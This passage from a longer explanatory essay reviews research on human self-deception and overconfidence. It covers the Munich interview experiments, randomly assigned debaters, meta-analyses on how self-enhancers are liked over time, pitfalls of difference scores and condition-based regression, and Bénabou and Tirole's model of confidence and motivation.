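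The effect also varied with personality. People who scored high on assertiveness were more confident whether or not they expected an interview. Among the least assertive, expecting an interview raised confidence by an estimated 12.5 points. So some people may be overconfident all the time, while others become overconfident only when it is useful.

### Choosing what to look at

The contestants in Munich received no new information between the test and their bets, so the experiment does not show how they came to rate themselves more highly. They may have remembered the easy puzzles better than the hard ones. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) studied the process more directly in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*. People offered money to persuade someone else of a particular conclusion processed the information they were given in a way that favoured it, and this bias led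 them to believe the conclusion themselves.

In *Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2019), participants could choose their own evidence. About 600 Americans answered 30 general-knowledge questions online. Half then wrote a short essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and afterwards estimated their own score, with a bonus for accuracy. The other half did these two tasks in the reverse order. Nobody knew what the second task would be until they had finished the first.

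The two groups did equally well on the test, with an average of 23.8 correct answers. Those who wrote the essay first thought they had answered 23.2 questions correctly, compared with 22.5 in the other group. Both groups underestimated their scores, but the essay writers were more accurate. The essay writers also thought they had beaten 73 per cent of the other participants, compared with 70 per cent in the other group. Both groups greatly overestimated their rank, so here the essay writers were less accurate. A motive to persuade can evidently raise people's opinion of themselves without making it less accurate.

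A third of the participants could check their answers to ten questions of their choice. People who were about to write the essay had correctly answered 80 per cent of the questions they picked, compared with 67 per cent for people who were about to estimate their score and were paid for accuracy. The essay writers' questions were typical of their test as a whole, so the higher figure doesn't show that they were looking for good news. The people paid for accuracy had done about 12 points worse on the questions they checked than on the whole test, presumably because they looked up the answers they were unsure of.

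Soldà and colleagues repeated this part of the study in a laboratory with 100 Australian students, and the results were closer to the theory. The essay writers picked questions on which they had done about 12 points better than on the whole test. They also overestimated their scores by 1.3 questions on average, while the other group underestimated theirs by 1.6. Their raw estimates of score and rank were higher too, but with only 50 people in each group, those differences could have been due to chance. The researchers had also predicted that expecting to persuade someone would inflate people's beliefs more when they could choose their own feedback. They found no clear evidence of this online, and they could not test it in the laboratory because everyone there chose their own feedback.

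Another possible explanation is that writing the essay raised participants' opinion of their performance, since they estimated their scores only after spending several minutes describing how well they did. The Munich experiments don't have this problem, because contestants stated their beliefs before they spoke to anyone.

### Believing the side you were given

Outside the laboratory, people usually choose which side to argue for, so it is hard to tell whether they believe something because they argue for it or argue for it because they believe it. Competitive debating is an exception, because organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two of them online.

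Debaters learned the motion and had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debaters spoke, the researchers asked them how likely certain factual statements were to be true. For a motion regretting the European Union's introduction of free movement, for example, one statement gave the share of British people who had told a survey that the Schengen area, where travellers cross most borders without passport checks, did their country more harm than good. Before the tournament began, the two sides had given the same answers on average. After preparing, debaters thought statements that helped their side were more likely to be true, and the two sides' answers were 7 percentage points apart. They were 6 points apart when the researchers asked whether teams arguing for the motion in other rooms would win most of their debates. Because the question excluded the debaters' own room, the answers did not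 reflect confidence in their own skill.

The gaps were about a quarter of a standard deviation and persisted after an hour of hearing the other side. In a third measure, debaters divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. The side they argued had no reliable effect on this choice before the debate and a small effect after it.

The researchers also tested whether people would drop these beliefs if holding them cost more. At the online tournaments, they paid up to 5 euros for some accurate answers and up to 50 for others. The larger prize did not narrow the gap in factual beliefs. The gap in expectations about other rooms shrank from 9 points to 5, but this estimate is too imprecise to show whether the money made a difference. Debaters did worse on the factual questions than the judges, who had no side to defend. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this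 cost debaters an average of 2 euros when the prize was 50, so anyone who was only pretending to believe something had a good reason to stop.

Experienced debaters showed about half the usual bias in their factual beliefs, but the usual amount in their expectations about other rooms. The judges of the online tournaments predicted a gap of about 10 points in factual beliefs, when the actual gap was 8, and their predictions about the other rooms were almost exactly right. So debaters still have this bias even though people in the debating world know about it.

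These beliefs were about the world, and we may not learn much about someone's view of himself from a shift in his view of migration. The debaters were not deceiving anyone either, because everyone in the room knew that the sides had been assigned at random. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the effect to preparation. Debaters think of more arguments for their own side than for the other, and then fail to allow for having gone looking for them. Someone who had to list arguments for one side, with no prospect of speaking to anyone, might end up believing them too. If so, the shift would be a by-product of one-sided thinking, and the audience would matter only because it gives people a reason to think that way.

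### A ball from an urn

To find out whether private confidence persuades, researchers need to change people's confidence without changing anything else about them. One study that Schwardmann and van der Weele cite found that students who were overconfident about their grades also seemed more capable to observers, but good looks or an outgoing manner might make someone both confident and impressive.

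In the main Munich experiment, each contestant saw a ball that the computer drew from one of two virtual urns. The urn held 15 black balls and 5 red ones if she was in the top half of her group, and 5 black and 15 red if she was not. A black ball was therefore good news, though a contestant in the bottom half could also see one.

Of 100 people who, like Anna, each have a 60 per cent chance of being in the top half, 60 will be in it, and 45 of those will see a black ball. Of the 40 who are not, 10 will see one. So 55 people see a black ball, and 45 of them, or 82 per cent, are in the top half. The other 45 people see a red ball, and 15 of them, or 33 per cent, are in the top half. Anna should therefore raise her estimate from 60 per cent to 82 after good news and lower it to 33 after bad news.

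If Anna's estimate of 60 per cent is right, her revised estimate will still average 60, since good news is slightly more common than bad. But in a group that overrates itself, bad news comes more often than people expect. If Anna's real chance is 50 per cent, she will see each colour equally often and her revised estimate will average about 58. This is roughly what happened to the contestants, whose average estimate fell from 62.0 to 58.3 after they saw the balls. People who knew about the interviews revised their beliefs in much the same way as people who did not. The prospect of persuading someone had made contestants more confident beforehand, but it didn't lead them to dismiss bad news.

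The experiment is useful because the computer sometimes makes errors. Two people outside the top half might see balls of different colours, and only chance decides which of them leaves with the higher opinion of herself. Among such people, those who saw a black ball will on average be as clever, good-looking and charming as those who didn't. If interviewers prefer the first group, the ball must be the reason.

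The interviewers were the people who had not heard about the interviews at the start. They sat opposite each contestant for a few seconds while the contestant stated, in one sentence, the probability that she was in the top half. She couldn't mention the colour of the ball. The interviewer then estimated the same probability, and an honest estimate gave the best chance of winning 10 euros.

Among contestants with the same real standing, those who had seen a black ball got ratings 5.7 points higher. Schwardmann and van der Weele calculate that each extra point of private confidence raised the rating by 0.32 points (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). The interval is wide because there were 96 contestants, of whom only about 24 should have seen a misleading ball. The black ball was also good news, so it may have raised ratings by putting contestants in a better mood, since a cheerful person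 may make a better impression whatever she thinks of her score.

Most contestants also lied. The researchers estimated that someone who privately put her chance at 40 per cent told interviewers it was about 68 per cent, while someone who believed it was 80 per cent said about 78. So sincere confidence reduced exaggeration but didn't replace it.

This allows a comparison between a liar and a believer who make the same claim, which is what Trivers's theory is about. Suppose two contestants both say 75 per cent, but one believes it and the other privately thinks 35. The researchers estimate that the interviewer will rate the believer about 12 points higher, though the real difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 22. The interviewers must have been responding to something other than the number they heard, such as a contestant's voice or face. They did better than most lie-detection experiments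 would suggest, since people usually do poorly in those.

Schwardmann and van der Weele's estimates suggest that private belief affected ratings more through contestants' manner than through the number they gave, although the researchers say that the two mattered about equally. A one-point increase in private belief raised the number by about a quarter of a point, which added less than a tenth of a point to the rating. The same increase in belief added another 0.29 points that did not depend on the number. The researchers advise caution about these figures because contestants chose their numbers instead of being randomly assigned them.

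If sincerity hides signs of lying, it should help more against people who know what to look for. In a third of the sessions, interviewers received a three-minute lesson in spotting lies. Their ratings followed contestants' real performance and showed no sign of following contestants' private confidence. But by chance, only 7 of the 48 contestants in these sessions saw a misleading ball (2 outside the top half saw a black one, and 5 in the top half saw a red one). That was too few to separate the effect of confidence from that of ability, so the question is still open.

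### From the motive to the impression

Combining the two results gives an estimate of how much people gain by raising their opinion of themselves before an interview. The prospect of an interview raised private beliefs by 4 to 6 points, and each point added about 0.32 points to the ratings. The gain is therefore between 1 and 2 points on a scale of 100, which is small but could decide a close contest.

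Schwardmann and van der Weele also tested directly whether having a motive to persuade makes people more persuasive. In the second experiment, they told half of the contestants about the interviews before asking for their private beliefs, and the other half afterwards but still before the interviews. The contestants who knew earlier did no better with the interviewers. The researchers had hoped that stating a modest belief would hold the others to it, but by the end of the interviews the two groups were almost equally confident. The contestants who learned later had probably talked themselves into more confidence as soon as they heard. This fits the theory, but it also means that the experiment didn't show that a motive to persuade makes people more persuasive.

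In Soldà and colleagues' study, reviewers thought that participants who wrote the essay first had answered 22.4 questions correctly, compared with 21.8 for those who first tried to judge their own score. The difference was no longer reliable after the researchers took participants' real scores into account. Using data from participants who could choose their own feedback, they estimated that each extra question someone believed he had answered correctly raised the reviewers' guess by about 0.6. This estimate assumes that the order of the tasks affected the essays only by changing what people believed, which the researchers call a restrictive assumption. For instance, people who have just tried to judge their score accurately may write a more cautious essay without believing anything different.

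Smith and colleagues report that participants who had convinced themselves were more persuasive to others. The theory predicts this, but people who put more effort into a task may both look harder for helpful evidence and make a better case. In the debating study, debaters whose beliefs happened to match their randomly assigned side scored higher. Random assignment rules out the explanation that good debaters choose sides they believe in. But someone who already agrees with a motion has probably thought about it more and has better arguments ready, which would help even if the judges could not tell whether the speaker was sincere.

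### How far the results reach

The experiments on self-assessment produced smaller effects than those on other beliefs. Schwardmann and colleagues compared their debating results with seven laboratory studies, several of them on legal bargaining or financial advice, in which beliefs shifted by an average of 0.87 standard deviations. The shift was 0.31 in the Munich experiments, 0.11 in Soldà and colleagues' online study, and an average of 0.18 over the three measures for the debaters. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals' preference for striking results may have raised the laboratory average, and that experimenters may choose topics on which people are easy to sway.

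Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner's 2019 replication of one of these studies points to the same conclusion. In the original 1995 study, 94 people negotiated over a fictitious lawsuit. Those who learned which side they were on before reading the case disagreed much more about what settlement was fair than those who learned it afterwards. Hippel and Hoeppner found the same effect at about half the size. If the other laboratory effects shrink as much when replicated, the shifts in self-assessment would still exist but would help very little in an interview.

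Participants in these experiments faced almost no consequences for overestimating themselves. In the earlier inequality, self-deception beats lying only if its advantage with listeners exceeds E, the harm a person does himself by acting on a false belief. In Munich, E was a fraction of a cent, because the contestants' only decision that depended on their real ability was one small bet. Von Hippel told Scientific American that anyone whose career depends on persuasion should convince himself first. The claims worker could follow this advice, gain a point or two with his manager and then skip the training course he needs. Mercier, in the same article, thinks that overconfidence may backfire in the long run, and hour-long experiments cannot show who is right. How people's opinions of an overconfident colleague change over weeks or months is a separate question, which researchers have studied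 by following groups.

In the Munich interviews, the computer made each interviewer's four ratings add up to 200, so the average stayed at 50 however confident the contestants were, and one contestant could gain points only if another lost them. If all four had talked themselves up equally, none of them would have gained anything, but anyone who stayed realistic would have lost points to the other three. A bias can spread under these conditions without making anyone better off, and employers who rely on confidence may end up hiring the wrong people.

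Most of the participants were students or online workers trying to win small sums from strangers. Their behaviour shows that people can adjust their opinion of themselves to suit an occasion, but they may have learned to do this. By their twenties, people have had many chances to notice that they do better in interviews when they feel confident, and the Munich participants who expected confidence to help them were the ones whose beliefs seemed to rise most. Natural selection might have produced the bias itself, or only a general ability to learn what works. To tell these apart, researchers could run the same experiments with young children, or in societies that disapprove of boasting. An inherited bias should still appear in these groups, though perhaps more weakly, while a learned one should be missing or even reversed.

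## Are people who overrate themselves liked more or less as time passes?

The Munich interviewers judged each contestant in seconds and never had to work with her. The claims worker's colleagues see him every weekday and notice when his cases come back. If they think less of him as they get to know him, his high opinion of himself could hurt him more over a year than it helped him at his first appraisal.

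Psychologists have studied this by following strangers as they get to know each other, and by comparing what strangers and acquaintances think of the same kind of person. Their findings conflict, partly because some ask whether people like someone who overrates himself and others ask whether people look up to him. Many also measure self-enhancement in a way that can make it seem helpful or harmful when it is neither.

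### Liking, status and a reputation for ability

The worker's colleagues can like him, defer to him or think he is good at his job, and one doesn't always come with the others. They might let him run the weekly meeting because he speaks first and sounds sure of himself, yet avoid sitting next to him at lunch. Trivers's theory predicts most directly that they will think he is good at his job, since that is the false belief he would be passing on. Whether he benefits depends on whether they then do things like recommend him for promotion or cover for him when he is ill.

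Psychologists sort many of these judgements into agency, which covers competence, drive and dominance, and communion, which covers warmth, morality and helpfulness. People can overrate themselves on either, for example by thinking they are cleverer or kinder than they are. Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2018) pooled the research on both kinds in *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, a meta-analysis of 299 samples with 126,916 people. In analysing how other people saw self-enhancers, they counted ratings of assertiveness, dominance, leadership, prestige and status as agency, and qualities such as warmth, honesty and trust as communion. Their agency results therefore reflect status more than a reputation for ability.

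### The first meeting and the later ones

Delroy Paulhus's *Interpersonal and intrapsychic adaptiveness of trait self-enhancement* (1998) is the best-known study of how impressions of self-enhancers change over time. Paulhus had small groups meet repeatedly for discussions. Self-enhancers made a good impression at the first meeting, but by the seventh the other members rated them unfavourably.

Much of the later research concerns narcissists, who combine a grandiose view of themselves with vanity and a sense of entitlement. In 2010, Mitja Back and colleagues showed strangers short videos of people introducing themselves. According to a summary in *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, the strangers judged narcissists especially favourably because of their neat appearance, charming facial expressions, self-assured movements and humour. Narcissists kept this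 advantage when the strangers watched without sound.

The silent videos show that narcissists can win people over without making any claims. The videos are weaker evidence for Trivers's idea that a false belief spreads from speaker to listener, because someone can dress neatly and smile well without believing anything false about himself.

Back and others explain why narcissists lose their initial appeal by distinguishing two strategies they use to maintain their grand view of themselves. *From Spark to Strain?* describes narcissistic admiration as seeking admiration by being charming and asserting one's uniqueness, and narcissistic rivalry as putting others down and demonstrating superiority over them. In *Behavioral processes underlying the decline of narcissists' popularity over time* (2015), Marius Leckelt, Back and colleagues followed small groups of strangers over a few weekly meetings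 and found that narcissists became less popular as the initial benefit of admiration shrank and the harm done by rivalry grew.

If Leckelt and colleagues are right, narcissists lose friends mainly because they treat people badly, and less because others discover that they overrate themselves. The claims worker overrates his own work but need not sneer at anyone else's, so the decline in narcissists' popularity may be poor evidence about his.

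Dufner and colleagues compared studies in which the raters had never met the person with studies in which they had. Among strangers, self-enhancement correlated at 0.11 with how favourably they rated the person overall, across 22 samples with 3,633 people. Among raters who had met the person, the correlation was −0.04, across 30 samples with 7,201 people, and the 95 per cent confidence interval (−0.09 to 0.01) included zero. This second correlation hardly changed when Dufner and colleagues left out romantic partners and family members.

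These correlations are small. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.11 means that about 54 of every 100 people in the more self-enhancing half will be in the better-rated half, compared with 50 if there were no relationship. With a correlation of −0.04, about 49 will be. On average, then, self-enhancers lose a slight advantage but don't become noticeably unpopular, which is a milder result than Paulhus's.

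Different people took part in the two sets of studies, so the comparison cannot show that anyone's reputation declined. "Longer acquaintance" also meant only that the rater had met the person before, which could cover both a second meeting and years of friendship. Averaging across these cases could hide a fall in popularity after several months.

The results differ when agency and communion are separated. People who overrated themselves on agency got higher agency ratings from others, with a correlation of 0.21. The correlation was 0.25 among strangers and 0.11 among acquaintances, though the figure for acquaintances came from only seven samples and its interval ran from −0.04 to 0.27. People who overrated their agency also got slightly lower ratings on communion (−0.10). Dufner and colleagues suggest that this happens because one person can be dominant only if others give way, and those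 who give way may see that person as egoistic. People who overrated their own warmth or morality got somewhat higher ratings on communion (0.12).

Most of these studies measured self-enhancement with questionnaires on narcissism or on how favourably people describe themselves. A favourable self-description may be accurate, and narcissism involves disregard for others as well as a high opinion of oneself. Dufner and colleagues therefore looked separately at the few studies that compared people's self-ratings with a standard. In these studies, the relationship with agency was just as strong (0.25, in three samples with 399 people), but the relationship with communion was close to zero (−0.02, in three samples with 2,325 people). Perhaps people find narcissists cold because narcissists disregard them, and would not mind someone who only overrates his talents. Dufner and colleagues think three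 studies are too few to decide.

Popularity could also lead people to overrate themselves, since those whom others admire have some reason to think well of themselves and may end up thinking too well. Testing this requires measuring both popularity and self-enhancement more than once. In *Antecedents, consequences, and mechanisms*, Dufner, Reitz and Zander did so with 709 German pupils, whose average age was just under 12. They assessed the pupils' opinion of their own schoolwork, their well-being and their popularity with classmates three times in one school year. The meta-analysis cites this study as evidence that self-enhancement and well-being may reinforce each other.

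### How subtraction misleads

A simple way to measure self-enhancement, or how much someone overrates himself, is to subtract his test score or his colleagues' rating of him from his rating of his own ability. Researchers then check whether people with larger differences are better liked. Statisticians have warned for decades that this method can produce relationships that aren't there.

The danger is greatest when the same colleagues rate both the claims worker's ability, which is the standard for judging his self-rating, and how much they like him. People tend to rate those they like highly on everything and those they dislike poorly on everything. Colleagues who dislike him will therefore mark down his ability too, and he will seem to be disliked for overrating himself, even if his opinion of himself is fair.

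Suppose colleagues' ratings of ability and liking have a correlation of 0.5, people's ratings of themselves are unrelated to both, and all the ratings are equally spread out. Self-rating minus colleagues' rating of ability will then have a correlation of −0.5/√2, or about −0.35, with being liked. This correlation is entirely error, because nobody in the example likes or dislikes people for what they think of themselves.

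Dufner and colleagues found this pattern in real data. In eight samples, researchers had measured self-enhancement by subtracting other people's ratings from self-ratings, and had also used other people's ratings as the outcome. In these samples, self-enhancement correlated at −0.22 with favourable ratings. In the 50 samples that avoided this method, the correlation was 0.02. Dufner and colleagues concluded that earlier reviews were too pessimistic about self-enhancement because those reviews relied on studies that used the method. The figures above for strangers and acquaintances exclude the eight samples.

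Using a test score as the standard removes this problem but leaves another. In this invented example, four colleagues rate their own ability from 0 to 10, take a test marked on the same scale, and receive an average liking rating from the rest of the office.

| | Self-rating | Test score | Difference | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 9 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Carla | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Dev | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
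| Ewa | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Here the liking ratings are copies of the self-ratings, so the office likes people who think highly of themselves, whether or not they are right. Carla overrates herself by four points and Dev rates himself accurately, yet the office likes them equally. Ben is better liked than Carla although he overrates himself less. The difference between self-rating and test score still has a correlation of 0.45 with liking, because the self-rating is part of that difference. A researcher who used the difference would therefore report that people who overrate themselves are better liked.

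### Two coefficients instead of one difference

Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2018), in *Why Condition-Based Regression Analysis (CRA) is Indeed a Valid Test of Self-Enhancement*, explain how to avoid this mistake. Instead of subtracting, the researcher keeps self-view and ability apart and estimates how each is related to the outcome:

outcome = b0 + b1 × self-view + b2 × ability

Here b1 compares people of the same ability who rate themselves differently, and b2 compares people who rate themselves the same but differ in ability. People overrate themselves more if they have a higher self-view at the same ability or a lower ability at the same self-view. If overrating oneself makes people popular, both should make them more popular. Humberg and colleagues therefore accept that self-enhancement is related to the outcome only if b1 is positive and b2 is negative.

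In the office example, b1 is 1 and b2 is 0, so the data fail the test. They would have passed if Carla had been better liked than Dev, who rates himself the same as she rates herself but with more justification.

In practice, Humberg and colleagues check two equivalent conditions, that |b1 − b2| is larger than |b1 + b2| and that b1 is larger than b2. The first condition holds exactly when b1 and b2 have opposite signs, and the second then shows that b1 is the positive one. Only the first has to be statistically significant, so this approach needs one fewer significance test.

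*Enhanced versus simply positive* (2018) introduced the method and applied it to three studies of people's views of their own intelligence, with 566 participants in all. The results suggested that many effects earlier researchers had attributed to self-enhancement came from a positive self-view alone. In *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019) used five studies with 2,823 people to compare six hypotheses about which kind of self-view is best. The studies covered reasoning and vocabulary, and measured both well-being and relations with others. Most of these measures depended chiefly on how positive the self-view was. Self-enhancement had some effects, but the data generally contradicted the ideas that accurate people do best and that people who overrate themselves slightly do best.

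Joachim Krueger, Patrick Heck and Jens Asendorpf objected to the method in 2017 because the difference between b1 and b2 depends on b1 in much the way that the old difference score depends on the self-view. Humberg and colleagues agree, but reply that their method never relies on that difference alone. If b1 is 5 and b2 is 3, the difference is positive, but the data fail their test because b2 is not negative. Klaus Fiedler claimed in 2021 that the method gives wrong answers when there is a suppressor effect, meaning that including one predictor in the equation changes the apparent influence of the other. For instance, ability can be positively related to popularity overall and still have a negative b2 once self-view is taken into account. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues call this criticism unwarranted in *The true role that suppressor effects play in condition-based regression analysis*. Their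 method compares people with the same self-view, so by their reasoning the overall relationship between ability and popularity is irrelevant.

Failing the test does not refute Trivers's evolutionary theory, which predicts only that a person of a given ability does better with a higher opinion of himself. The coefficient b1 measures that effect, and b2 need not be negative. Suppose people in an office like both confidence and competence, so that liking equals 1 + 0.5 × self-view + 0.3 × ability. Since b2 is positive, Humberg and colleagues would say that self-enhancement as such is not related to liking. But if Dev, whose ability is 6, raised his self-rating from 6 to 9, his liking score would rise from 5.8 to 7.3, so he would gain from a false belief about himself.

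A positive b1 still doesn't show that a high self-view causes popularity. Tests miss some of what people know about their own ability, so someone with a high self-view may be better than his score suggests. Researchers who follow groups over time can also rarely assign confidence at random, the way the Munich researchers did.

### Grades in a London tutorial

Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, asked the same students twice about reputations for ability. The 73 participants were first-year students at two London universities, in 12 tutorial groups of about eight people. They had been at university for three weeks, and 71 of them had not known anyone in their group before enrolling.

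At the end of the first tutorial, each student privately predicted the grade and rank that everyone in the group, themselves included, would get on the next assignment. A correct prediction earned one pound. The lecturer later marked the assignments without knowing whose they were. Lamba and Nityananda subtracted each student's actual grade from the grade the student had predicted for themselves and called the result self-deception. They also subtracted the actual grade from the median grade the other students had predicted for that student, and called this deception.

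Students who scored higher for self-deception also scored higher for deception. The correlation was 0.31 for grades and 0.42 for ranks, after allowing for actual results. About six weeks later, among 59 students, it was 0.40 for grades and 0.47 for ranks. Lamba and Nityananda concluded that others overrate people who overrate themselves, and underrate those who underrate themselves.

Both scores are calculated from the same actual grade, which is a reason to doubt the correlation between them. A student who wrote a poor essay because of a cold would seem to have deceived both himself and the other students. If a student's own prediction, the other students' prediction and the actual grade were completely unrelated and equally spread out, the two difference scores would still have a correlation of 0.5, higher than either of the correlations that Lamba and Nityananda reported for grades.

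But Lamba and Nityananda allowed for this by holding the actual grade constant, which amounts to comparing students who got the same grade. Among those students, subtracting the grade lowers every prediction by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the correlation between what students predicted for themselves and what others predicted for them. The shared grade therefore cannot explain the result. In the first tutorial, actual grades were also almost uncorrelated with students' predictions for themselves (0.03) and with other students' predictions for them (−0.01).

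Students agreed with one another about who would do well, but their predictions were only partly right. Predicted ranks correlated with actual ranks at 0.39, both for students' own predictions and for other people's, so the students were not simply guessing. One possible reason for their errors is that they had noticed real differences in ability that a single assignment failed to show. A student who had read widely would expect a good grade and might sound well informed in the tutorial, then choose a bad essay question. She and her listeners would have judged her ability correctly and been wrong only about one mark.

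Some tutors may also have given the impression that marks would be generous. Everyone in their groups would then predict high grades for themselves and for one another, which would produce a correlation across groups even if nobody influenced anybody else. Lamba and Nityananda controlled for group size and university, but this would not remove differences between individual groups. Generous marking can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't change anyone's rank, and the correlation was higher for ranks.

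Lamba and Nityananda also found that, in the first tutorial, students who overestimated their own grades overestimated other people's too (0.30). They interpret this as a possible sign that self-deceived people are easier to deceive, but it may instead reflect expectations about marking, since a student who expects lenient marking would make both errors. The marking explanation also fits the results for ranks, where the relationship was close to zero (0.07), and for the later tutorial, where it had disappeared for grades as well (0.01).

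After six weeks, students predicted one another's grades more accurately, with the average error falling from 1.90 grades to 1.27. Yet their judgements still leaned towards each person's own self-assessment as much as before. Lamba and Nityananda argue that peers' opinions could not have shaped these self-assessments, because the students hardly knew one another and never saw the predictions. This is reasonable for the first tutorial. By the later one, a student would have noticed whether people nodded or looked puzzled when she spoke, and might have adjusted her opinion of herself.

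The study therefore supports a lasting link between students' self-views and their reputation for ability, though probably few other people knew their grades. It doesn't show whether the link would last if everyone could see them.

### When others learn the truth

In *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (2012), Cameron Anderson, Sebastien Brion, Don Moore and Jessica Kennedy reported that overconfident people gained status in groups because they behaved in ways that others took as signs of ability. The group usually had no way to discover their actual ability.

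In *When overconfidence is revealed to others* (2013), Kennedy, Anderson and Moore then examined how groups treat people whose overconfidence is exposed. Such people could lose more than they had gained if others demoted them. In three studies, group members still viewed the people exposed as overconfident positively. This suggests that the penalty for a sincere error may be low, as von Hippel and Trivers proposed, but these groups lost little by trusting the wrong person, while a manager who has to redo a worker's returned cases loses much more.

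How people express confidence also affects how others judge them once their performance is known. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2019), in *Is overconfidence a social liability?*, had participants assess possible collaborators or advisers who were either overconfident or cautious. Some expressed their confidence in words, and others only through their manner. Overconfidence helped at first in both cases. Once participants learned how well everyone had performed, they thought worse of people who had claimed too much in words than of cautious people. But they still preferred people who had shown overconfidence only through their manner to cautious ones, possibly because someone who sat up straight and spoke firmly can deny having promised anything.

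People also dislike certain claims before anyone has checked them. Dufner and colleagues discuss the "hubris hypothesis" of Vera Hoorens, Constantine Sedikides and others, which holds that listeners are put off by a speaker who explicitly claims to be better than others, because they infer that he has a low opinion of other people, including them. The hypothesis cannot hold for self-enhancers in general, since people who know them like them about as well as they like anyone else. It may well hold for self-enhancers who make such comparisons aloud. If so, the claims worker would do better to say "I'm good at this" than "I'm better than most people here", even though he believes both.

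These findings fit the Munich interviews, where private confidence seemed to work mostly through contestants' manner. Sincerity may therefore help most through manner, which people punish least. A self-deceiver who announces his exact rank loses part of his advantage because listeners can check the claim. In the earlier inequality, L, the loss from being caught, would be small for a confident manner and much larger for "I'm among the best three".

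### How long the advantage lasts

Self-enhancers make slightly better first impressions overall, but this advantage is gone among people who already know them. They may become unpopular if they also belittle others. Their advantage in status is larger at first and seems to shrink with acquaintance, though it is unclear whether it disappears. A confident manner can protect status even after others learn the truth, at least during an experiment. For a reputation for ability, the longest evidence here is the six weeks of London tutorials. That evidence covers a few dozen students and cannot show that their self-views caused what others thought of them.

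None of these studies followed the same adults for years, though a manager and a department may know each other that long. The slight advantage that self-enhancers have with strangers could be enough for a salesman who meets ten new customers a day. It would seldom have helped a man who spent his life in a band of a few dozen people, because he would have met few strangers. For overrating himself to have left him more descendants, it would probably have had to bring him lasting status or a lasting reputation for ability among people who could see how well he hunted.

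## What else could explain flattering beliefs about oneself?

A man who hunts with the same few companions all his life will rarely convince them that he is better than he is. A high opinion of himself could still help him if it got him up on a cold morning after three days without a kill. Or it might not help him at all, and be a side effect of how people think or an honest guess from poor information. Each of these explanations could be true even if he never persuaded anyone. To choose between them and the interpersonal account, in which self-deception helps people deceive others, researchers have to find cases where the predictions differ.

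### Comfort and well-being

Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, argued from the evidence that most people share three "positive illusions": too favourable a view of themselves, an exaggerated sense of control, and too much optimism about the future. People feel more in control of dice, for example, when they throw the dice themselves. Taylor and Brown proposed that such illusions help people to be happy, care about others and work productively, especially after bad news. For decades, most psychologists who wrote about mental health had instead assumed that healthy people see themselves accurately.

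Part of their evidence is a 1980 study in which observers watched students do a group task and rated how friendly, warm and assertive the students were. Most students rated themselves more favourably than the observers did, but depressed participants' self-ratings were closer to the observers' ratings. This could mean that illusions keep people cheerful or, as Van Leeuwen suspects, that cheerfulness produces illusions. He points out that telling a cheerful woman she is a poor driver would disappoint her for a while but not change her outlook on life.

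Randall Colvin and Jack Block criticised the evidence in 1994. Taylor and Brown replied in *Positive Illusions and Well Being Revisited* (1994) that the critics had concentrated on three pages about how common illusions are and had not addressed whether illusions do people good. Taylor and colleagues (2003) tested this more directly, using several measures of self-enhancement and several judges of mental health, and found that self-enhancement and mental health went together. The meta-analysis by Dufner and colleagues found that self-enhancers were more satisfied with their lives and less depressed, across ages and cultures. In studies that followed people over time, self-enhancement predicted later well-being, so good spirits probably do not fully explain the link.

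It is less clear that people benefit from being wrong. Baumeister (1989) suggested that a slight to moderate distortion is best, because it cheers people up without giving them a dangerous basis for action, but when Humberg and colleagues compared hypotheses, the results did not support his.

If people flatter themselves for comfort, they should do it most when something has hurt their pride, and witnesses should make no difference.

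### Confidence as a way to keep trying

In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), the economists Bénabou and Tirole give three reasons why someone might prefer a flattering self-view to an accurate one. It feels good, it makes it easier to convince others, and it keeps them trying. The paper focuses on the third.

Their model starts from the fact that people give extra weight to the present. Suppose a training course would cost the claims worker 30 units of effort, and passing it would later bring him 100. A month ahead, both lie in the future, and he judges the course worth taking if his chance of passing is above 30 per cent. On the first morning, the effort is immediate but the reward is still distant and feels only two thirds as large, so he starts only if his chance is above 45 per cent. If he knows his chance is 40 per cent, he will plan to take the course but stay at home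 when it begins.

In general, if c is the effort, V the reward, δ the ordinary discount for waiting and β the extra discount on everything that isn't immediate, he wants in advance to try whenever his chance exceeds c/δV. When the time comes, he tries only if it exceeds c/βδV. (In the example, δ is 1 and β is two thirds.)

Now suppose his chance might be 20, 40 or 90 per cent, and 40 is twice as likely as either of the others. The average is 47.5 per cent, so if he knows only this, he starts the course. Seen from a month ahead, he loses 10 in the worst case, gains 10 in the middle one and gains 60 in the best, for an average gain of 17.5. If a test told him his exact chance, he would start only in the best case, and his average gain would be 15. The test would spare him a losing attempt a quarter of the time, but half the time it would put him off a course worth taking.

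A person can have good reason not to find out how able he is. Bénabou and Tirole add memory to this idea to explain flattering beliefs. With some effort, someone can dwell on praise and avoid reminders of failure. But he partly knows that he does this, so he discounts his happy memories. Even real praise becomes less convincing, because he may have forgotten the criticism that came with it. When forgetting takes little effort, most people in the model still overestimate their ability.

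Confidence can also make people lazy. If the worker needs only a bare pass, he may skip the course because he believes he is brilliant. Bénabou and Tirole use cases like this to explain why people sometimes play down their chances. Their theory predicts overconfidence where ability makes effort more worthwhile and modesty where ability could replace effort, whether or not anyone is watching. But one of their examples suggests that an audience matters too. Some people sabotage themselves before a test, such as by choosing a drug that impairs performance, so that they can't judge their ability from a failure. They apparently do this more in public, where it also gives them an excuse to offer others.

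Louisa Egan argued in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, a 2011 commentary on von Hippel and Trivers, that self-deception benefits the self-deceiver enough that it may have evolved for that reason alone. She therefore has to answer Trivers's question of why selection would make people cheerful or persistent through false beliefs rather than directly. Bénabou and Tirole's model suggests that the false beliefs compensate for impatience, but that doesn't explain why selection left people so impatient.

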